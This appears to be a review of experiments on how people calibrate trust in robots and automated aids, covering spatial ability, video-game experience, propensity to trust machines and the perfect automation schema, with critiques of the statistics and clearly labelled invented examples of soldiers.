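Reasonable evidence supports the first step in this argument, that people with higher spatial ability take in visual information faster. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier RoboLeader experiment in which these people scanned the robots' video significantly faster.

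There is some evidence that faster reading also helps people catch the robot's errors. In the 2011 experiment, people with higher spatial ability coped better when RoboLeader missed most of the necessary route changes. But catching these omissions meant noticing an event on the map, which is itself a visual search task. Compliance depends on a different skill, judging whether a proposed route is wrong.

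The last two steps in the argument are that people with high spatial ability are better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and that their trust therefore follows the robot's reliability more closely. The RoboLeader experiments of 2010, 2011 and 2013 tested neither step, because they compared people with high and low spatial ability on targets found, routes changed and questions answered, but not on how many right and wrong proposals they accepted.

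Spatial skill could also make trust less well calibrated. Someone who can easily plan a route may be confident enough to ignore the robot even when it is right. That person would still perform well overall, so a count of targets would not reveal the poor use of good advice.

The 2011 and 2013 results are consistent in one respect. People with low spatial ability gained the most from RoboLeader when it worked and fell furthest behind when it missed things. They depended on it more because it was doing work they found hard. This need not involve overtrust, since a person can know a robot is unreliable and still lack the skill to make up for its mistakes.

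### Does spatial ability explain the gamers' advantage?

In *The Role of Spatial Ability in the Relationship Between Video Game Experience* (2008), Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues asked why gamers plan better routes for robots. Some records list the paper under Keebler, Schuster and colleagues. The participants were 120 University of Central Florida students, who worked in pairs. The researchers randomly assigned one member of each pair to control a drone and the other to control a ground robot.

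The vehicles moved through a 1:35 scale model town. The students planned routes on a shared map, and hidden assistants, acting as the robots' software, moved the vehicles along them. Only the drone could reach some objectives, and only the ground robot could reach others. Three raters judged how many objectives the correct vehicle had reached, and the average of their counts was the pair's score. Before the mission, the students took a test of spatial visualisation and rated their familiarity with video games from 1 to 6.

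| Correlation | Ground-robot operators | Drone operators |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming and spatial ability | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gaming and route score | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Spatial ability and route score | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Among the ground-robot operators, all three correlations were significant. The researchers then tested for mediation, or whether gaming improves route planning by way of spatial ability. When they added spatial ability to a model predicting route scores from gaming, the standardised coefficient for gaming fell from 0.42 to 0.21 and was no longer significant (p < .08). The coefficient for spatial ability was 0.46. Spatial ability therefore accounts statistically for about half of the gamers' advantage.

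Schuster and colleagues interpret this as evidence that games improve spatial skill, which then improves route planning. But people with good spatial skills may enjoy games more and also plan better routes whether or not they play. Gaming would then have no effect of its own, yet its coefficient would shrink in the same way. A regression on measurements taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations.

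For the drone operators, only the correlation between gaming and spatial ability was significant. The researchers suggest that the drone's restricted flying zone and view from above made its routes less demanding. This explanation is plausible for spatial ability, where the two roles differ clearly. For gaming, the difference between 0.42 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance with 60 people in each role.

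These findings do not concern trust, because the students planned the routes themselves and received no recommendations to accept or reject. The experiment helps explain why gamers perform better with robots, but a gamer with this advantage could still trust a robot too much.

### Gamers' cooperation with automation

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) came closer to measuring use of a machine's advice. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles while software assigned the tasks and regularly prompted them to consider a new plan. The researchers varied how often these prompts came.

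People with video-game experience tended to collaborate more with the software and performed better as a result. Those who ignored the prompts and demanded new plans at their own pace increased their own workload and made the vehicles less effective. Because cooperation was usually the right choice in this system, the result doesn't show whether gamers recognise good advice or go along with whatever the software suggests. A study would need software that sometimes gives poor advice to distinguish these explanations.

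### Do gamers overtrust an imperfect scheduler?

Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, measured trust directly in such a system. The participants were 48 students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 35 men and 13 women aged 18 to 32. Five of the 48 had served or were serving in the military. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles in two 20-minute missions, searching for targets, tracking them and destroying hostile ones. An automated scheduler assigned the vehicles to tasks. Participants could create new search tasks or ask for a new schedule, but could not steer a vehicle themselves. Every two minutes, they were prompted on screen to rate their trust in the scheduler from 1 to 7.

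Clare compared people using an imperfect scheduler with a simulated "obedient" operator who went along with it. The obedient operator covered 56.2% of the search area, while the human participants covered 63.0% on average and the best of them reached 85.0%. Intervening could therefore improve coverage a good deal, but it could also reduce it, since people covered less than the obedient operator in 16 of the 96 missions.

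Clare found that people who played games more often reported more trust in the scheduler (a correlation of 0.22). They also thought the system was performing better and expected more of it. They used the interface faster and spent less of the mission busy (−0.45). But gaming had almost no correlation with the area covered (0.01). Gamers started with higher trust than nongamers, but their trust fell to about the same level as the mission went on.

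The correlation between gaming and trust is weaker evidence than its p value of .037 suggests, because that value was calculated as if the 96 missions were independent observations, when each person contributed two. With 48 independent observations, a correlation of 0.22 would have a p of about .14. The correlation between gaming and less busy time would remain significant after the same correction. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that gamers work faster than that they trust more.

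Clare's argument that gamers overtrust the scheduler rests mainly on an attempt to change people's trust before the missions. One group read favourable comments from earlier users, another read unfavourable ones, and the rest read none. The favourable comments described the system as easy and intuitive, while the unfavourable ones included a complaint that the scheduler's decisions were hard to understand (*In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine*, The Psychologist, 2015).

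Among the 18 gamers, who played video games at least weekly, those who had read favourable comments reported 35% more trust during the missions than those who had read unfavourable ones, but covered about 10% less area. The gamers who had read unfavourable comments asked for new schedules more often (p = .015) and created more search tasks (p = .036). Among nongamers, the comments changed reported trust but had no significant effect on behaviour or performance.

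This is the most direct evidence that gamers can trust automation too much. When gamers trusted the scheduler less, they intervened more and seemed to do better, as expected if their trust had been too high. But the comparison involves only 11 gamers, six who read favourable comments and five who read unfavourable ones. The difference in area covered had a p-value of .086, again with each person's two missions counted separately. Clare looked closely at gamers only after other results had drawn attention to them, so the finding is exploratory.

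Clare, Cummings and Repenning later published it in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. The abstract states without qualification that frequent gamers had a higher propensity to overtrust automation. *The Psychologist* went further and described overtrust among experienced gamers as long established. It also reported that the unfavourable comments lowered trust, but Clare found no significant difference between people who read them and people who read nothing.

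### Other evidence on gamers' trust

In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015) had 101 participants supervise several simulated drones for an hour. Gamers performed better on a demanding surveillance task and trusted the automation more when conditions were demanding. This agrees with Clare's finding of higher trust, but it does not show that the extra trust was unwarranted.

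By contrast, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that people with more gaming expertise used an automated aid less when its reliability was low. This is consistent with well-calibrated trust and hard to reconcile with a general tendency among gamers to overtrust machines.

Both findings could be true, because gamers may be willing to hand over work when busy and also quick to notice when an aid performs badly. Gamers' trust in Clare's scheduler fell during the mission, but so did the trust of nongamers who had started with a high opinion of it.

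No experiment here reports how often gamers and nongamers accepted individual recommendations that were wrong. Clare's interventions and the use of the aid in the 2016 experiment come closest, but there is no record of which of Clare's schedules should have been accepted, and the 2016 experiment links gaming only to overall use of an unreliable aid.

### Gaming and general cognitive ability

Researchers often explain gamers' advantage with robots by the idea that games improve attention. Wright and colleagues, for example, cite studies in which gamers had more flexible visual attention and better visual memory. If that were the explanation, gamers would have more attention to spare for checking a robot, and gaming might improve trust calibration much as high attentional control does.

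*Is Playing Video Games Related to Cognitive Abilities?* (Unsworth et al., 2015) gives reasons to doubt such a relationship. In two experiments, people completed tests of working memory, reasoning and attention control, and reported how much they played. In the first experiment, experienced players did better than nonplayers on several tests. But when the researchers analysed the full range of participants in both experiments, nearly all the relations between playing and test scores were close to zero.

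Comparing only the extremes can make a weak relation look strong. Suppose gaming and a test score correlate at 0.2 and both follow a bell curve. Gaming then accounts for 4% of the variation in scores. But the 10% of people who play most would score, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations above the 10% who play least, which many psychologists would call a fairly large difference. Leaving out everyone in between also hides the many casual players who score as well as the enthusiasts.

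This criticism applies only partly to the robot experiments. Wright and colleagues kept every participant in the analysis, and Schuster and colleagues used a six-point scale, so neither compared only the extremes. The near-zero correlations cast more doubt on the idea that gamers have better attention in general than on the results. Gamers may supervise robots better because the tasks, like games, involve a screen, a mouse, a map and several things happening at once. Clare's finding that gamers finished the same work in less time fits this explanation.

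Green, Kattner and colleagues (2017), in *Playing Some Video Games but Not Others Is Related to Cognitive Abilities*, replied that the type of game matters. Unlike a card game, a shooter requires rapid switching between targets, so a measure that combines all games could hide a real link. By this argument, Wright and colleagues were right to separate action gamers from everyone else. The scale that Schuster and colleagues used is more open to this criticism because it covered "any type of video games".

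*Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* (2017) reports three meta-analyses, each combining several hundred results. The first covered correlations between gaming skill and cognitive ability, the second covered differences between players and nonplayers, and the third covered the effects of training people on games. Overall effects were small or null in all three, and the third provided no evidence that playing games improves cognition. These averages span many kinds of games and tests, so they could still hide a benefit of one kind of game for one ability.

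Bediou, Rodgers and colleagues examined that possibility in *Effects of Action Video Game Play on Cognitive Skills*, a later meta-analysis of action games only. Four of its six authors had also signed the reply to Unsworth and colleagues. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the methods before the results were known, which makes it harder for researchers on either side to choose the analysis that suits them.

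The dispute over whether action games improve attention is about cognitive tests, and resolving it would not settle how gamers treat a robot's advice. Even if the games do improve attention, a gamer might use the extra attention to check the robot, or might focus on another task without checking the robot.

### Gender, age and self-selection

People choose whether to play video games, so gamers may differ from nongamers in other ways, most obviously in gender. If more men than women in a sample play action games, an effect of gaming may look like an effect of gender, or the reverse. In the 2015 drone experiment, Lin and colleagues found that women were at no disadvantage once the analysis accounted for gaming experience. This suggests that gaming, or something associated with it, explained any difference between men and women in that task.

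Wright and colleagues did not adjust their gaming result for gender or age. They found no significant relation among gaming, attentional control and the two kinds of spatial ability, but their sample of 30 was too small to rule one out. If nine of the 13 gamers had been in the high group for spatial orientation, compared with six of the 17 others, the difference would still not have been significant on the test they used. Schuster and colleagues found a clear correlation between gaming and spatial visualisation in both of their groups of 60.

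Age is less of a problem within these experiments because most participants were young adults, but it matters more when the results are applied to a wider workforce. The article in The Psychologist, by a human-factors consultant, describes older control-room operators who do not trust touch-screen systems to work in an emergency and want separate back-up devices. If older operators also play fewer games, gaming would correlate with greater trust in a mixed-age sample even if it had no effect on trust.

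Other leisure habits can predict performance. In Clare's experiment, people who watched more television found fewer targets (p = .003, again counting missions). Clare suggests that television does not exercise the skills the task requires, but it is just as possible that people who are good at fast, complicated tasks prefer to spend their evenings on something else. A similar explanation could apply to gaming. People who already like computers and find them easy to use may be more likely both to take up games and to trust an automated scheduler initially.

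Adjusting for gender, age and spatial ability would remove some of these differences, but not unmeasured ones. Experiments that randomly assign nonplayers to play a game avoid this problem, but to test effects on trust, they would need to measure how participants respond to a robot's advice afterwards as well as their cognitive test scores.

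## Does a general readiness to trust machines predict trust in a particular robot?

The gamers in Clare's experiment at first trusted the scheduler more than nongamers did, but lost most of that extra trust as the mission went on. They had seen little of the scheduler's work when they first rated it, so those ratings can't have depended much on its performance. One likely source of such first opinions is a person's propensity to trust machines in general.

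### First impressions and experience

Initial trust is a person's attitude to a particular robot before seeing it work, and learned trust is what develops from watching it succeed and fail. In *The More You Know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) describe trust as vague and quick to change at first, but more stable with experience. If so, a general readiness to trust machines should predict initial trust better than learned trust.

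In the best-known test, published in 2008 as *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. The students could use an automated screener, whose quality varied between groups. They answered the same six questions about their trust in the screener before and after the task, and completed a separate measure of their propensity to trust machines.

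The six questions measured different things at the two times. Students' general propensity to trust machines predicted their early answers, while their later answers depended much more on the machine. Propensity still mattered at the end, mainly by changing how students reacted to what they had seen. Those with high propensity gained more trust in a good machine and lost more in a bad one.

Merritt and Ilgen also found that students saw the same machine differently. Perceptions of the screener accounted for 52% of the variation in trust over and above its actual characteristics. That figure probably overstates the role of perceptions, since rating a machine as competent is close to saying that one trusts it. Still, it shows how much people can disagree even after working with identical equipment.

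Not every experiment has found that the influence of propensity fades. *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task* found that trust fell over the session and that people with higher propensity reported more trust on average, but propensity was no more closely related to the first rating than to the last. One possible reason is that when everyone works with the same machine, its quality cannot explain differences in trust between people, so propensity explains a larger share of them.

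In an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated an AI system's accuracy from 0 to 100 before receiving any feedback on it. Each additional point of propensity to trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, raised the estimate by about 8 points. The effect fell to about 7 points after controlling for participants' knowledge of AI.

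### What propensity does to calibration

High propensity raises initial trust regardless of how reliable the robot is. Suppose two soldiers differ by 2.5 points on that five-point scale. Foster, who has high propensity, expects a new route-planning robot to be right 85% of the time, and Grant expects 65%. Planning alone, either soldier would choose the right route 75% of the time. Each follows the robot only if they expect it to do better than that, so Foster follows it and Grant does not.

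| Soldier and robot | Expected reliability | Actual reliability | Error in trust | Right routes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster, good robot | 85% | 90% | 5 points too low | 18 |
| Grant, good robot | 65% | 90% | 25 points too low | 15 |
| Foster, poor robot | 85% | 60% | 25 points too high | 12 |
| Grant, poor robot | 65% | 60% | 5 points too high | 15 |

Foster gains three routes with the good robot and loses three with the poor one. If half of an army's robots are good, the two soldiers do equally well on average. Foster's propensity to trust is an advantage only if more than half are good. Neither soldier is better at telling which kind of robot they have.

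Experience makes the soldiers' first impressions matter less. Suppose both watch a robot make 20 recommendations and learn how each turned out, and both give their first impression as much weight as ten observed recommendations. Foster's estimate for the poor robot is then (10 × 85 + 20 × 60) ÷ 30, or about 68%, and Grant's is about 62%. For the good robot, their estimates are about 88% and 82%. The gap between the soldiers has shrunk from 20 points to about 7, and both would now follow the good robot and ignore the poor one.

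But Grant has to see the results of advice she isn't taking. A soldier who switches the robot off, or never looks at its proposals, gets no evidence that it would have been right. Foster sees the results of the poorly performing robot's advice every time he follows it. Undertrust may therefore last longer than overtrust, although an overtrusting soldier may learn of the robot's error by being ambushed.

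People also differ in how they learn. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes earlier studies that found three groups of people whose trust changed differently over time. One group updated their trust roughly as Foster and Grant do. A second group's trust swung dramatically, and a third, the "disbelievers", had extremely low trust in automation. Most of these studies used automation that was right more than 70% of the time, so the disbelievers probably trusted it too little.

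In the invented example, Foster's trust in the poor robot falls further than Grant's simply because it starts higher. A higher starting point cannot explain why people with high propensity would also gain more trust in a good robot, as Merritt and Ilgen found. Pop (2013), in *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*, found a similar pattern with 176 participants who searched 200 X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in its reliability, upward and downward. A 2014 journal article with the same title reports the same result for 225 participants. Both used the same task and number of images, so the samples may overlap, and it is safer to treat the two results as one finding.

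Pop's explanation is that participants with high expectations tended to blame the aid's errors on the situation and not on the aid itself. Someone who decides that a robot misread a road because of the dust learns when to check it, instead of dismissing it as useless and learning only to trust it less. In the 2014 article, the difference between the groups disappeared when researchers manipulated what people believed had caused the errors.

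This sensitivity is close to what Lee and See call resolution, which is only part of calibration. A person's trust could follow every change in a robot's reliability and still always be 15 points too high. High propensity may so make trust less accurate at first but more responsive later. High propensity is different from the belief that automation is perfect, which may make a first error damage trust more.

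### A map and an intelligence officer

A soldier may have to choose between a robot's advice and a colleague's. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) presented this choice online to 126 undergraduates (66 men and 60 women, average age 19) from a political science course at North Carolina State University.

The students first completed a questionnaire on dispositional trust. Each then had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map showed where bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active, and recommended one route. An intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. After choosing a route, the students rated their trust in the map and in the officer, their workload, and how risky the situation seemed.

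Students with higher dispositional trust reported more trust in both the map (a standardised coefficient of 0.33) and the officer (0.50). Dispositional trust, workload and perceived risk together accounted for 33% of the variation in trust in the officer. The paper gives 23% for the map, but the published F(3,122) = 8.19 corresponds to about 17%.

A trait that raises trust in both advisers does little to predict which one a student will prefer. If a trusting student rates both the map and the officer one point higher, the gap between her ratings stays the same. Trusting students might lean towards the human, since the coefficient for the officer was larger, but Pearson and colleagues did not test whether the two coefficients differed.

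The researchers also did not analyse which route the students chose. The experiment therefore shows that the trait predicts how people rate an automated adviser, but not whether it predicts whose advice they take. Because the ratings came after the choice, some students may have rated a source highly to fit the decision they had just made. The students made only one choice and received no feedback, so the results concern something close to initial trust.

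When sources give conflicting advice, people's trust in each source is a poor guide to whether they will use its advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave simultaneous advice to people screening X-ray images, some from an automated aid and some from what the participants believed was another person. Participants often used neither.

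### Trust in machines, trust in people and complacency

The questionnaire that Pearson and colleagues used included the statement "I believe in human goodness", which concerns people rather than machines. This may be why the scores predicted trust in the officer more strongly than trust in the robot.

*Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (Hass, 2019), a dissertation at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, measured trust in people and trust in machines separately. In the first of its two studies, which surveyed 349 students, propensity to trust machines had almost no correlation (0.06) with trust in people, as measured by Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale. Other researchers now treat the two as separate traits. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024), an online study of 669 people, compared them directly and produced a short scale for technology alone.

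It is puzzling, then, that a scale with items about human goodness predicted trust in a map at all. Its other items may have been less specific to people. Some students may also have chosen high numbers on every questionnaire.

Complacency potential is also distinct, because it concerns whether people check on a machine. A pilot may think highly of autopilots in general and still scan the instruments out of habit. In Hass's first study, propensity correlated at 0.35 with the trust items of the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which ask, for instance, about computer-aided surgery. The two measures share about 12% of their variation, even though Hass had left out the complacency items that deal with reliance, safety and confidence. Trust in people correlated slightly negatively with the same items (−0.14).

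An experimenter could therefore easily get a different answer by choosing a different one of these questionnaires. None of them records whether a person checks a machine, so a high score for complacency potential is only a prediction about behaviour.

### Stated trust and use of the machine

Hass did observe behaviour in the second study. The participants were 244 students, most of whom had no medical training. For each of 100 photographs of skin, they chose whether to judge for themselves if cancer was present or let an automated system decide. The system was right 60% of the time, which the students had to work out from the correct diagnosis shown after every image.

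On average, participants handed over 37% of the images to the system. They had rated their trust in it after five practice images, before the main task. This rating correlated at only 0.14 with later use, explaining about 2% of the variation. The trust items from the complacency scale explained about 3%. Neither trust in people nor any of the personality traits Hass measured, including extraversion and desire for control, was significantly related to use.

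The effect is also small in practical terms. A student whose initial trust was one standard deviation above average would have handed over about four more images out of 100. The typical spread around the average was 30 images, so nearly all the differences in use had other causes.

Trust measured after the task correlated with use far more strongly, at 0.62. Because the ratings came after the decisions, this does not establish that learned trust drives behaviour. Students who had used the system a lot may have concluded that they must trust it. They had also seen more of its work. A student who judged an image herself learned the correct diagnosis but did not see the one the system would have given. Students who began with doubts therefore had fewer chances to revise them, much like Grant.

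Hass argues that the students used the automation too little. In the first study, people had judged 56 of the 100 images less accurately than the system would, so handing over about 56 would have made sense. But the students were right about 67% of the images they kept, better than the system's 60%. They may have kept the easy ones. Without knowing how they would have done on the images they gave away, we can't tell whether handing over four more would have helped or harmed.

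The military evidence is similar. Ranes and colleagues gave 17 Army aviators a six-item questionnaire on propensity to trust automation before the flying tasks. Each additional point on it was associated with about 1.4 more points on the trust checklist they completed after each trial (p = .047). Yet propensity did not predict how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on themselves or whether they followed prompts to do so. They also did not use automation that was 90% reliable significantly more than automation that was 70% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough to busy operators. Each trial lasted only about five minutes, so the aviators may also have had too little time to notice the difference.

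These aviators averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, which makes them far more relevant to the Army than undergraduates are. But a researcher would need about 380 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the one in Hass's experiment.

Other researchers have reached a similar view of AI advice outside the military. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict people's reliance on AI assistance. The paper instead examines the trust people report during the task, on the hypothesis that it would predict whether someone switches to the AI's answer on the next problem.

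Trust in a particular machine seems to affect behaviour in some settings. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) separated an operator's decision to use a machine from the decision to watch it for errors. In an X-ray screening task with 253 undergraduates, trust in the automatic screener and liking for it had significant effects on both decisions, while extraversion and conscientiousness had none. Merritt and Ilgen, however, concluded from their 2008 experiment that extraversion and propensity to trust machines can both improve predictions of use, partly because their effects depend on how good the machine is. If high propensity increases use of a good machine and reduces use of a bad one, the average effect across both could be near zero.

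There is also an arithmetical reason to expect only a weak link between propensity and use. If propensity correlates with trust in a robot at 0.33, trust correlates with use at 0.3, and propensity affects use only through trust, then propensity will correlate with use at about 0.33 × 0.3, or 0.1. That amounts to 1% of the variation in use. A researcher would need nearly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

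Two soldiers can also differ in how much they trust a robot and still make the same choices, as Foster and Grant did after 20 recommendations. A difference in trust affects their choices only when one trusts the robot enough to use it and the other would rather do the job alone.

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) describes how far propensity to trust machines affects behaviour as uncertain, but still recommends measuring propensity to anticipate problems. The link between propensity and stated trust is better supported, since it appears among undergraduates, Army aviators and users of AI. The evidence suggests that propensity has at most a small effect on people's use of a machine, and no experiment covered here shows that it changes how often they accept a robot's right advice and reject its wrong advice.

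In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose to test how propensity to trust relates to trust in a particular robot and to how much work people give it. They will measure about 100 Americans' propensity to trust machines and propensity to trust people, then have them sort shapes on a conveyor belt with a robot called Otto, which can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time. Participants will decide what share of the work to give Otto and report their trust after every 20 pieces. Because Otto's capability and its share of the work are both percentages, the researchers can compare them directly. Otto can run out of time but never sorts a shape wrongly, so the study can test whether trusting people give a robot too much work, but not whether they believe it when it is wrong.

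## What happens when someone expects automation to be perfect and it makes a mistake?

People with a high propensity to trust machines tend to trust a new robot at first, but this propensity does not determine how they will react to its first mistake. One soldier may blame dust on a camera, while another decides that the robot is useless. Researchers have tried to explain the second reaction with the perfect automation schema, the belief that automation performs almost perfectly and that it either works or is broken. In theory, someone with this belief will trust a robot a great deal at first and then, after seeing it fail, trust it less than it deserves.

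### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

The idea came from experiments by Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma and her colleagues, including Linda Pierce of ARL. Each participant, a student, viewed about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage, and the student had to decide whether one was there. A "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a program that looked for contrasts suggesting a human being, also classified each slide.

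*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports what students expected of this aid before they had seen it work. Some students learned that they would see the detector's decisions, and others that they would see a previous participant's. The researchers told both groups that their aid was not perfect. On average, students still predicted that the detector would make only about 14 errors in 200 slides (93% correct), compared with 46 for the person (77% correct).

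Students were much less willing to rely on the detector when they had to choose between its decisions and their own. In one set of experiments, they judged each slide before seeing the detector's decision. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the detector's, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions.

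*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) compared automated and human aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they preferred the automated aids, but they were more likely to neglect a good automated aid than a good human one. The researchers explained this gap by assuming that people have a perfect automation schema, an expectation that machines will not make mistakes. On this account, a machine's mistake contradicts what people believed about it, while a person's mistake changes little because they expect people to make mistakes.

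The researchers therefore inferred the schema from a gap between what the students said and what they did, and the students gave other reasons for relying on themselves. In one of the experiments in the 2001 report, only 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others thought it fairer to earn coupons for their own work. The researchers also suspected that people overrate their own ability and like to feel in control.

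Those reasons explain why students preferred themselves to any aid, but not why they neglected the machine more than the person. Concerns about fairness should have led them to neglect the person more, since 44% of students with a human aid gave a moral reason for relying on themselves, compared with 17% of those with an automated one. The greater neglect of the machine is therefore the best support for the schema in these early experiments.

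It also mattered when students saw the detector's verdict. In another experiment, they saw it before making their own decision, and knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Whatever the detector's accuracy, their error rate was 27% when it was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and her colleagues took this as a sign that students depended on the aid too much. It is weak evidence of overtrust, because anyone who gives an aid's advice any weight will make more errors when the advice is wrong. But it shows that students did not simply dismiss an aid they knew to be imperfect.

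### Explaining why the aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three further studies, which tracked Cameron University students' trust in an automated aid as they gained experience with it. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

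Explaining why a detector makes mistakes may help by letting people attribute an error to a specific cause. A student who sees the detector report a soldier in an empty field may conclude that it is faulty if she has no explanation. If she knows that it responds to contrast, she can blame a dark bush, and the error no longer gives her a reason to doubt its other reports. This fits Pop's finding that luggage screeners with high expectations tended to blame an aid's errors on the situation.

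But explanations did not improve calibration. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted and used it more, even when it did not deserve the extra trust. Accurately explaining a robot's weakness can therefore replace undertrust with overtrust, perhaps because people assume that an error they understand no longer matters. To improve calibration, an explanation would have to make students doubt the detector in front of a dark bush and believe it elsewhere, which Lee and See call specificity.

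### What the theory predicts

The prediction is that people who believe more strongly in perfect automation will lose trust more sharply after an error. The early experiments could not test this because they did not measure the belief. In the 2002 work, Dzindolet and her colleagues only assumed that people held it, in order to explain a difference between two kinds of aid. A later paper, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, mistakenly credits that work with observing sharper falls in trust among people with stronger beliefs.

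The two parts of the belief may also have quite different effects. In another invented example, three soldiers watch a new robot make one wrong recommendation and then five right ones. Hayes and Irwin begin by expecting it to be right about 97% of the time, and Jones expects 80%. Hayes and Jones learn gradually, giving their initial expectation as much weight as ten observed recommendations.

Irwin thinks in all-or-none terms, so to her the robot either works or is broken. She is 95% sure that it works. She expects a working robot to be right 99% of the time and a broken one to be right only half the time. An error is then 50 times as likely from a broken robot as from a working one, so a single mistake cuts her confidence that the robot works from 95% to about 28%.

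| Soldier | Expected reliability at first | After one error | After five right recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes (high expectations, gradual) | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| Irwin (high expectations, all-or-none) | 97% | 63% | 95% |
| Jones (modest expectations, gradual) | 80% | 73% | 81% |

Hayes starts with much more trust than Jones but loses only about two points more. Irwin starts at the same level as Hayes and loses almost four times as much. In this example, high expectations alone increase the loss of trust only slightly, and nearly all of the extra loss comes from the belief that a robot that makes a mistake must be broken.

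Irwin's trust also recovers quickly, as long as she keeps watching. But if the robot is right 85% of the time, her trust is badly calibrated, too low after the error and too high after the recovery.

For Hayes, by contrast, the error improves calibration, since 88% is much closer to the truth than 97%. A steep fall in trust therefore doesn't by itself show that someone undertrusts a robot. For the theory to hold, trust must also fall below the level that the robot's reliability warrants.

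There is some evidence that people who expect too much of automation can lower their expectations without then underrating it. In two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four, researchers gave people automation that was right 75% of the time, but told some it was 90% reliable and others that it was 60% reliable. After the first day, the people who had expected 90% judged it about accurately, while those who had expected 60% kept underrating it until the end. However, the first group had not been told to expect perfection, and expectations set by researchers may be easier to give up than a lifelong belief about machines.

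### The first questionnaire

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first scale for the belief. Stephanie Merritt, who had studied propensity to trust with Ilgen, co-wrote the paper. People rate the scale's eight statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some statements measure high expectations of automation, and the others measure all-or-none thinking.

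In two studies, participants completed the scale, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost significantly more trust after the aid made errors, but people with higher expectations did not. This matches the invented example and supports the prediction for only half of the schema, all-or-none thinking.

The two parts were also only weakly related, so someone who expected automation to perform superbly was not much more likely than anyone else to think that it either works or is broken. Huber and colleagues concluded that these might be separate traits, and that all-or-none thinking was the better measure of the schema. They thought high expectations were closer to a general propensity to trust machines.

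That conclusion preserves the prediction but changes the explanation for it. The original theory was that trust collapses because people expected too much. If all-or-none thinking causes the collapse and is nearly independent of high expectations, many of the people most upset by an error may never have expected perfection. For example, a soldier who thinks most military software is either sound or useless, and suspects this robot is useless, would score high on all-or-none thinking, but an error would only confirm the soldier's low opinion of the robot.

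The fall in reported trust cannot show whether people with high all-or-none scores ended up trusting the aid too little or were quicker to correct an overly favourable opinion of it.

### Robots and F-16 pilots

Three later studies used the two-part scale with machines closer to military ones. The first two used a human–robot interaction simulator. In the third, F-16 pilots gave their views of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain in an article on trust in the system that pilots sometimes fly a properly working aircraft into terrain without realising it is there, and that such crashes are a significant cause of pilots' deaths.

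In all three studies, people with higher expectations of automation reported more trust in the machine, while all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust. In 2015, Huber and colleagues found what seems to be the reverse, but they related the scale to how far trust fell after errors, whereas the later studies related it to how much people trusted the machine. High expectations could raise trust without making it fall further after errors, and all-or-none thinking could increase only the size of the fall.

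The three studies therefore support the first half of the theory, that people who expect automation to perform very well trust a particular machine more. This half is less surprising, because a pilot who agrees that automation performs very well in general is likely to agree that a particular system does too. The more distinctive second half is about how people react to a mistake, and it can't be tested on pilots who have not seen the system make one.

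*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes a study in which avoiding needless activations was a prominent influence on pilots' trust in automation. One pilot thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its advantage. These results are valuable because the pilots were military professionals judging equipment on which their lives could depend.

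Switching off an imperfect system can worsen performance. In the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, each additional 10% of the task that Army aviators spent with their imperfect automation on was associated with a score about one point better. But one pilot's prediction of what other pilots would do is not a measurement of their behavior, and pilots might switch off a system that intervenes needlessly even if they never expected it to be perfect. An unwanted pull on the controls is annoying and could be dangerous even for a pilot who expects mistakes.

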